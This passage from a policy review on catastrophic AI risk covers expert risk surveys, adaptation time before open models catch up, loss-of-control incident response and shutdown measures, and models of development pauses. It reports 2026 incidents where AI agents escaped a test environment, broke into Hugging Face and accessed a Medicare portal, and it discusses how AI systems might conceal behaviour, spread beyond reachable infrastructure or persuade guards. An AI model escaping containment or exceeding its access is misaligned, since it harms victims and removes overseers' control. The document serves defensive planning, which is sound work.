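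They did so for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
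| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with goals people did not intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, the experts expected mitigation to remove roughly 40% to 60% of each risk. The estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigation.

The 12% figure does not measure the effect of a particular policy. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests. They did not ask which measures work or what they cost. The experts' probability estimates may also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good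 records. The proportional reduction is probably a little more trustworthy, since an expert who exaggerates a risk is likely to do so in both scenarios.

Combining the figures requires knowing how the risks are correlated. If 24 risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71% if the risks were independent, but 5% if they always struck together. The study did not estimate this combined probability and warns that the risks are likely to be correlated.

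A smaller study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), asked 24 US experts about 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. The experts also considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

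The experts were judging both whether a government would adopt a measure and whether it would work, so a low rating does not mean that the measure would fail if adopted. Both panels answered before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed what is politically possible. Surveys like these can show what informed people expect and where they disagree, but not how often catastrophes will happen, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

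### When postponing a failure makes it worse

Both panels assumed that safety measures help if they work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that some could do harm because they work for a while. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also worked on the survival stories.) They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because falling now would break a few bones but falling from higher up could kill her.

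The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. But the argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

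Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that it takes precision, whereas causing damage does not. Even if AI helped improve safety, a brief period in which danger got ahead could be disastrous. But a risk that remains every year does not make failure certain if it falls fast enough. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding failure for 500 years is less than 1%. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of avoiding failure forever is about 98%. The disagreement is therefore about whether safety can keep improving that quickly, and the fallibility of people and equipment is a reason to doubt that it can.

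The argument's greater weakness is that it concentrates on the first failure. Suppose that a safety measure would prevent an early failure that kills E people, but a later one could kill L people. Let q be the chance that the measure also prevents the later failure, and r the chance that the early failure, if it happened, would lead people to prevent the later one. The expected deaths are

without the measure: E + (1 − r) × L

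with the measure: (1 − q) × L

so the measure does harm only if r − q is greater than E/L. If E is 10,000 and L is a million, r has to exceed q by more than one percentage point. That is a low bar, which is why the argument is hard to dismiss. But someone still has to show that a small disaster would teach people more than the safety measure would prevent, and if r is no greater than q, withholding the measure just adds 10,000 deaths.

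Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar reply, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They answer that the later disasters may not be certain with AI, and that destroying the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more funding, which would make the final catastrophe come sooner. Yet they call it somewhat naive to think that one large failure would end AI development for good. If they are right, a smaller failure is even less likely to end it, although it might still make the next failure less likely.

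People can also learn from much smaller events. The Hugging Face break-in was nowhere near a failure that kills 10,000 people, but it led OpenAI to pause training and rebuild its security. Companies can disclose incidents like this while keeping all their safeguards.

Others accept that a failure will come and want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but they warn that even a measure that leaves the average date of failure unchanged could make things worse by spreading out the possible dates. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but a failure that is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 does 34 units on average.

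They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab. Isolated test environments and tested shutdown controls may be closer to handles than to chalk. A quick fix that gets a model through its tests so that training can continue is closer to chalk. Refusing to train a more powerful model is like neither, because it keeps the climber near the ground. Their own list of possible policy consequences includes bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware.

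## Preparing for, responding to and recovering from a failure

Most defences against AI failures take months or years to build, so they generally need to be in place before a failure happens. People also need some idea of what they are defending against, and they often get some warning of AI misuse.

### The adaptation buffer

New AI capabilities usually appear first in a few models that companies keep on their own servers, and later in models that anyone can download. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

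Toner thinks governments should make the most of this period because, as training costs fall, they cannot keep a dangerous capability out of circulation forever. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

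She would spend the buffer on projects such as teaching critical infrastructure operators about coming attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and means these only to illustrate the kind of effort required.

Companies can make the buffer end later by waiting before they publish a capable model, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives. For example, some companies run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

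Some people think defenders will stay ahead because they can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner agrees that this can work to some extent. But a hospital still has to buy the new defence, install it and train its staff, and an attacker has no such process.

### How long the buffer lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures this with an index that combines many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

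The two measures of the gap between open-weight and frontier models have moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI earlier estimated the general gap at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. AISI's figure is more relevant to anyone who defends computer networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

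The buffer may also be longer than these figures suggest. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that did better than earlier open models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks and could not complete the hardest ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Interconnects points out that standard tests run models without the software tools that companies train them to use, so the measured gap may differ from the gap in practice.

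The lag between models is also only an approximation of the time that defenders have:

usable buffer = date on which attackers can use the capability − date on which defenders learn of it

If a company uses a model internally for three months without telling anyone what it can do, defenders lose three months of preparation time. They also lose time if someone steals a closed model's weights or bypasses its safeguards before an open model catches up.

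Few defences are ready in four months. The table compares some lead times with buffers of four and seven months. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for the two laws, which require AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Defence | Time from start to effect | Four-month buffer | Seven-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
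| Installing a software fix | Days for a careful company; over two months for many others | Usually in time | Usually in time |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025 to January 2026) | About 3 months | In time | In time |
| First Covid-19 vaccine with full trials (January to December 2020) | About 11 months | 7 months late | 4 months late |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025 to January 2027) | About 12 months | 8 months late | 5 months late |

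Most of these times make the responses look faster than they were. Vaccine developers in 2020 were building on years of earlier research, and manufacturing enough doses for the world took much longer than getting the first vaccine approved. The figures for the laws leave out the months legislators spent debating them. Even a finished software fix may not be installed in time. Microsoft published a fix two months before the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, but the attack still disrupted British hospitals that had not installed it.

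Work on a defence with an 11-month lead time and a four-month buffer has to start seven months before anyone demonstrates the capability. Defenders have only a forecast to go on at that point, which favours defences that would be useful against many threats, such as spare vaccine capacity. They may also have to prepare for several capabilities at once. If a new dangerous capability appeared every four months and each defence took 11 months, they would usually be working on two or three. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years.

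### Resilience or restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Restriction depends on a single chokepoint, so a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a country with no other defenses. Resilience helps against attacks from any source. Screening DNA orders, for example, also hinders terrorists who don't use AI.

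Their main evidence comes from computing. When the first worms spread across the internet, people responded by paying for reports of software flaws, improving operating systems and installing fixes faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have made better use of them than attackers.

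They also worry about how hard restrictions are to undo. The US government once tried to control the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later governments lifted those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorism with dynamite led to an expansion of government surveillance that the country came to accept. Preparation is usually easier to abandon. A government that decides it no longer needs a stockpile of masks can stop replacing them, and loses only the money it spent.

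Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner object to restrictions meant to last indefinitely, which would have to become more intrusive every year. These arguments don't rule out a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well, and Toner wants the most capable models to stay closed for months or years before open equivalents appear.

Their proposal is hard to carry out because it needs competent government. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to act, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies by executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not well known for competence at this kind of work. If it needs years to get organised, a buffer of four months won't be enough. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon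 Requires Endurance*, offers governments a more selfish motive to prepare. He argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life, so a country that wants to compete in AI has to be able to cope with them.

A more basic objection is that adapting after the fact would be too late for some harms. The worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a short time teenagers could bring down major websites, but the victims recovered and improved their defences. If terrorists could release engineered viruses for an equally short time, they might kill millions of people before defenders caught up. This is a strong objection to learning from attacks as they happen, but a weaker one to preparing in advance, since stockpiles and disease monitoring would save many lives in the first outbreak. No later improvement would help after extinction or a permanent loss of control, though. Toner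 limits her argument to misuse for a similar reason, which is that people have long experience of powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

### The phases of a response

Organisations already have a routine for dealing with hacked computers. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into four phases:

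1. Preparation
2. Detection and analysis
3. Containment, eradication and recovery
4. Post-incident activity, in which people review what happened and improve their preparation

Gruetzemacher adapts this cycle to loss of control over an AI system. In his version, people detect the incident, verify that it is real, contain the system, neutralise the threat and then recover. He concentrates on the last three steps and leaves detection and verification to others.

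Those early steps are weak, according to Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. AI developers do most of the detecting themselves, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and modify open models without monitoring. There is also no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer that sees something alarming may waste time deciding whether to tell anyone. Somani and colleagues want developers to agree on escalation procedures and practise them, and governments to consider making reporting mandatory.

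The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, Level 3 repeated ones, and Level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm or signs of deliberate concealment. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A common scale would help people agree on how serious a situation is, but officials can raise the level only as fast as incidents are noticed. If a system concealed its behaviour well enough, they might still assign Level 2 to a situation that was really at Level 4.

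Governments have begun to plan for such emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In an exercise that RAND has run four times, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and wants agreements prepared in advance that states can adopt when a crisis occurs.

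### What governments cannot improvise

Preparing for one expected disaster can leave a government unready for a slightly different one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that governments plan around what they must be able to do in any crisis.

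They describe each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. They collected 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which cover loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without specific preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores how well it would work and how much harm it would do.

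Only 13 capabilities have been rated so far, and governments would usually have to prepare all but one of them in advance. The gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise was 62% for loss of control, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential.

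That last result makes a response very different from a series of defensive layers. With layers, one success is enough to stop the disaster. If a response needs 12 capabilities at once, a single failure can ruin it. Suppose that each works with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 work is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

If a scenario requires 12 measures to work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 89%. A government that perfects 11 of them and neglects the last may gain nothing in that scenario, although the 11 could still be useful in others.

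The pilot also shows that a government planning only for the more likely crises would miss the need to be able to contain models, computing power, deployed systems and infrastructure. Coordination between institutions was useful in many scenarios, but containment was required only in the worst ones. Like insurance, the ability to contain a failure would look like a waste of money in most years.

These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers treat the results as tentative. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two researchers making each judgment. The method does not establish when a government should invest. Their cheapest recommendation, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is for governments to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and check whether its staff know whom to call at the AI companies.

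### How long people took to notice two incidents

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 give some idea of the delays in practice. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. The other, a few weeks earlier, was access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First known step in detection | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI knew of the access in August |
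| Tracing | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Not a separate step |
| Disclosure by OpenAI | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government |
| From start to disclosure by OpenAI | 10 days | 84 days |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes the incident disclosed on 21 July as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them, a week after the attack ended. The victim had publicly reported the attack four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

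The speed of the off switch hardly mattered here. The time during which a system can do harm is roughly

time to notice + time to trace the source + time to decide + time to stop

Even a stop command that works in 35 seconds is little help if nobody discovers the source of an attack until nine days after it starts, as happened in July. OpenAI would have had to trace that attack within about two days to interrupt it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that an AI failure could spread across connected networks in minutes and that its source may be hard to identify. People could not trace such a failure in time, so some safeguards would have to work before anyone knew the cause.

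In the Medicare case, between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, depending on when in August it found out. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline for reporting could shorten the second delay, but shortening the first requires better monitoring. Prompt reporting still matters because the owner of the affected system is usually best placed to check what happened and close the security gap.

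Repair took longer than containment, as OpenAI had still not finished moving to safer environments in August. Two incidents at one company are too few to show how long detection usually takes. They may make it look quicker than it is, because incidents that nobody has noticed can't be counted.

### Ranking emergency measures

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 covers wider restrictions on data centres, networks and autonomous robots. Class 2 covers widespread emergency shutdowns, including those of power and factories. The table lists measures from mild to extreme. Its speeds are rough judgments, because nobody has taken most of these measures against an AI system.

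| Measure | Speed once ordered | Collateral damage | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an agent's access or stop its work (Class 0) | Seconds to minutes | Lost work | Yes, almost at once |
| Shut down one data centre (Class 0) | Fast if the operator cooperates | Its customers lose service | Yes, after safety checks |
| Shut down a cloud region or many data centres (Class 1) | Slower, because several companies must act | Businesses and public services stop | Mostly; some losses remain |
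| Disconnect networks (Class 1) | Fast only with preparation; extremely hard worldwide | Severe disruption of supply chains within days | The connections, yes; harm from shortages, only partly |
| Shut down power and production (Class 2) | Fast where operators have physical switches | Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water | The power, yes; the deaths, no |
| Disable electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (Class 2) | Immediate, with uncertain results | Damaged infrastructure and a risk of nuclear war | No; people would have to replace what it destroyed |

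In a 2025 RAND assessment of the most extreme of these options, Michael Vermeer found that an electromagnetic pulse might fail because some equipment is shielded, and that shutting down the whole internet would face formidable technical and logistical barriers. The measures at the bottom of the table therefore do the most damage but are not the most reliable. Gruetzemacher replies that even partial disruption of networks could slow an AI system down, although the system would probably keep spreading.

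A measure is worth taking if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it causes:

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, s the chance that the measure stops it, L the loss if nobody does, and C the collateral damage. Suppose that an AI system might kill 100 million people, and that cutting the power would have a 50% chance of stopping it but would kill a million. Leaders should then act if p is above 2%. If the country had stored food and medicine and the shutdown would kill only 200,000, they should act above 0.4%. This is the calculation behind Gruetzemacher's argument that preparing for shutdowns lowers existential risk. It makes leaders more willing to order one in time.

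He nevertheless wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone takes a Class 2 measure. If leaders acted whenever the probability reached 2%, they would respond to about 49 false alarms for every real emergency, and each of those responses would kill a million people. But he concedes that leaders may be unable to get high confidence quickly. When the harm from acting and the harm from not acting are both irreversible, waiting for more evidence is sensible only if leaders can still act afterwards.

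The cause of an incident affects how officials should use these measures. If several AI systems have accidentally entered a harmful feedback loop, an automatic circuit-breaker can separate them and engineers can soon reconnect them. Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit-breakers disconnect the systems if the breakers themselves fail. If an AI system is working against its operators, he wants officials to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

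Escalating step by step keeps the damage in proportion, but it can be too slow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. If officials spent that period on the mildest measures, they might have to use the harshest ones later, with less chance of success. They could decide in advance how long to try each step before moving to the next.

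### Neutralising, recovering and reviewing

Restrictions have to stay in place until people have neutralised the threat, so the collateral damage depends on how long that takes. If a network shutdown costs $10 billion a day, a two-day search for hidden copies of the system costs $20 billion and a thirty-day search costs $300 billion. Reconnecting the network takes the same effort after two days or thirty, but the longer shutdown does far more lasting harm.

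Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. He also suggests an idea from Vermeer, a specialised AI system that hunts down the rogue one. That system would probably need as much freedom as its target, so officials might end up with two systems they could not control. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the damage was already close to existential.

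Recovery has to repair the harm from the response as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher prioritizes government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. He would judge a recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. If a country restored its electricity within a week but left emergency powers with one official or one company, he would consider the recovery inadequate, because people might find that transfer of power much harder to undo than the outage.

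After a failure, somebody has to find out what went wrong. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a standing procedure for reviewing AI incidents, and that officials, companies and non-profit organisations rehearse together. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so other companies have perhaps three to five months to apply the lessons before similar capabilities are widely available. Plans also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of 15 American disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them involving terrorism, which kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

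### When response stops being possible

People can respond to a loss of control only while

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the system needs to put itself out of reach

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 measures are designed for a system that depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A system that has spread to enough private devices may no longer depend on such infrastructure.

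*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Including persistence is useful because a severe incident can still be temporary. For a society that has become vulnerable to losing control, the playbook recommends combining testing, monitoring, deployment rules and emergency plans to hold off the loss indefinitely. This is demanding because the safeguards would have to work for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

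Some people believe there would be no time to respond. Gruetzemacher cites Yudkowsky and Soares, two pessimists about advanced AI, as assuming that a loss of control to a superintelligent system would be unmanageable. He disagrees because he thinks engineers can make some of these cases extremely costly to manage rather than impossible. For example, they could build robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, or fit power stations with physical switches that hackers could not override. People would not have to outsmart the system if it had to break a cryptographic code or a law of physics to escape.

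*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses similar optimism at RAND. It points out that if this optimism were justified, defences that could stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also work if the system were obeying a terrorist, a rogue state or a company that wanted to take over. Even open models would then no longer be an existential risk.

The people who operate such a defence are probably its weakest part. If engineers closed every technical route, an AI system could still try to persuade a guard to turn the key. Gruetzemacher accepts this, but considers it progress if the system has to rely on persuasion, which is less certain to work than a software attack and which somebody might report. His argument is plausible if the system has to deceive many people quickly, but weaker if it can spend years gaining their trust. Many of the defences would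 also have to exist in most countries before the dangerous system did, so governments would have to start building them before anyone could settle the argument.

A gradual loss of control is harder still to manage, because it may never trigger an alarm. Once organisations had lost the staff who could do the work without AI, they could still switch the AI off, but doing so would stop hospitals and food deliveries, so nobody would dare. Grid operators and hospitals could find out how dependent they have become by running for a day without their AI systems, while it is still easy to switch them back on.

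## Pauses and other ways of delaying the danger

A government that cannot prepare for a dangerous AI system in time may try to delay it. Delay does not make anything safer by itself, and existing AI systems can do harm in the meantime. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous the wait is and what people achieve during it.

### When a pause lowers the total risk

State hazard accumulates with time spent at a given level of AI capability, because a model in use has a new chance every month to act against its operators. It resembles the danger to mountaineers camped below a cliff, where every extra night adds to the risk that rocks will fall on the tent. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. It is present however fast developers make the advance, just as a crevasse the mountaineers must cross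 is as dangerous next week as it is today.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. After a pause, developers still take the steps they postponed. Delay therefore tends to increase the total danger unless people use the time to make the later systems safer.

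To compare the two effects, one can add up the hazard rate over time. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1% a month for a year gives 0.12, or a chance of about 11%. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead if work continues, w the hazard per month of waiting, d the length of the pause in months, and f the fraction of the later hazard that research during the pause removes. The totals are

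without the pause: A

with the pause: w × d + (1 − f) × A

so the pause lowers the risk only if

f × A > w × d

Suppose a pause lasts six months and carries a hazard of 0.5% a month, which adds 0.03 to the total hazard. If the later hazard would otherwise be 0.5 and research during the pause cuts it by a fifth, the total falls to 0.43 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 39% to 35%. If research cuts the later hazard by only a twentieth, the reduction of 0.025 is smaller than the hazard added by waiting, and the chance of catastrophe rises slightly. Research has to remove at least 6% of the later hazard to offset the hazard of this pause.

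The formula assumes that developers resume at the pace they would have kept without a pause. The figure for w must also be complete, including any non-AI dangers that a more capable system would have reduced.

### Six ways to slow a company down

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggested four ways the government could start domestically. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan turned these suggestions into six rules and modelled their effects.

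All six affect how a company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models, and doing safety research. A chip assigned to one of these uses is unavailable for the others.

| Rule | What the company has to do | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for customers | Stop all research and use every chip to serve customers | That nobody is training or improving a model |
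| Pause for safety | Stop capability research and give its computing power to safety research | That the safety research is genuine |
| Minimum shares | Use, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company divides its computing power |
| Safety minimum | Move some computing power from customers to safety research | How the company divides its computing power |
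| Older models only | Use only models trained at least, say, nine months ago to help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | The risk itself |

The safety minimum does not delay anything, because capability research continues as before. The pause for customers is the easiest to start, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose it with almost no preparation. But companies could stockpile training data during the pause, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so progress might jump when it ended.

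Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects involve some of both. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its products would then give those improvements to its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant.

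The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling in principle because it allows a company to reduce danger without slowing down, for instance by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a design whose reasoning people can read. However, the ceiling depends on the judgment of outside assessors. Companies would pressure them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The suggested limit is also far looser than those in other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, whereas this limit would allow each company a one-in-a-hundred chance per month of permanently disempowering humanity.

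A ceiling also makes the length of the delay unpredictable. In Gan's main scenario, one ceiling delays progress by 12 months if safety research goes as expected, 25 months if the research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares cause the same delay however productive the research is, but the danger varies. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models without learning anything. A 21-month version of the rule about older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

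### Promising safety and speed together

A government may want to promise the public that the danger will stay below a ceiling, and promise the industry that no milestone will be delayed by more than a set number of months. Gan calls the second promise a development deadline, and it matters because of foreign competition. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of China's progress builds on that of American companies.

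Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. The deadline allows a year of delay.

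Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research works:

1. Without any safety research, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. This one would mean about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.)
2. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole task 17.2 months.
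4. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 that the deadline allows.

Safety research could therefore be somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes and still be fast enough. If it is less than about 57% as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule would make it possible to keep both promises. Even 57% may not be enough, since the calculation leaves no computing power for building the models.

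Gan proposes "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the company stops developing more capable models and devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. The scenario assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much and can keep to the schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

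Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as expected. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy could do so. At 69%, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full speed at the expected productivity. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because full speed would be more dangerous at 69% productivity.

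Under the policy, customers would lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years, and they would receive nothing for the first 30 months. A milder version would keep both promises if research were as productive as expected. It has 7.5 months of learning and then reserves 39% of computing power for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services, and the remaining risk would be 8%, compared with 2% under the stricter version at the same productivity.

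The model assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing during this time. Without that growth, the company could not replay its schedule so easily. But companies buy chips with money from customers and investors, so a company that served nobody for two and a half years would probably need a government to pay for its chips.

It also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. A monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A group of companies that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The results are much better only because the danger is far below the ceiling most of the time.

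The main inputs are estimates rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% as an example, said it was highly uncertain, and guessed that risk assessments could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower median probabilities, of 5% to 10%, for comparable outcomes. The productivity thresholds stay the same if the original risk is lower, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If a government kept the same ceiling, it would be easier to meet.

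### Pausing early or late

A government that could pause AI development for a full year would also have to decide when to do it. An early pause protects people from all the dangers that come after it, while a later one gives researchers more capable models to study and to help with their work.

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning. A one-year pause then, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. That three-point difference is small compared with the 45 points that the immediate pause removes.

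A pause can easily come too late, however. From about month 16 or 17, stopping for safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is so dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Under the same assumptions about research and obsolete knowledge, the company can meet a looser risk ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it starts the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would not produce enough lasting knowledge, and a later one would begin after the company had broken the ceiling.

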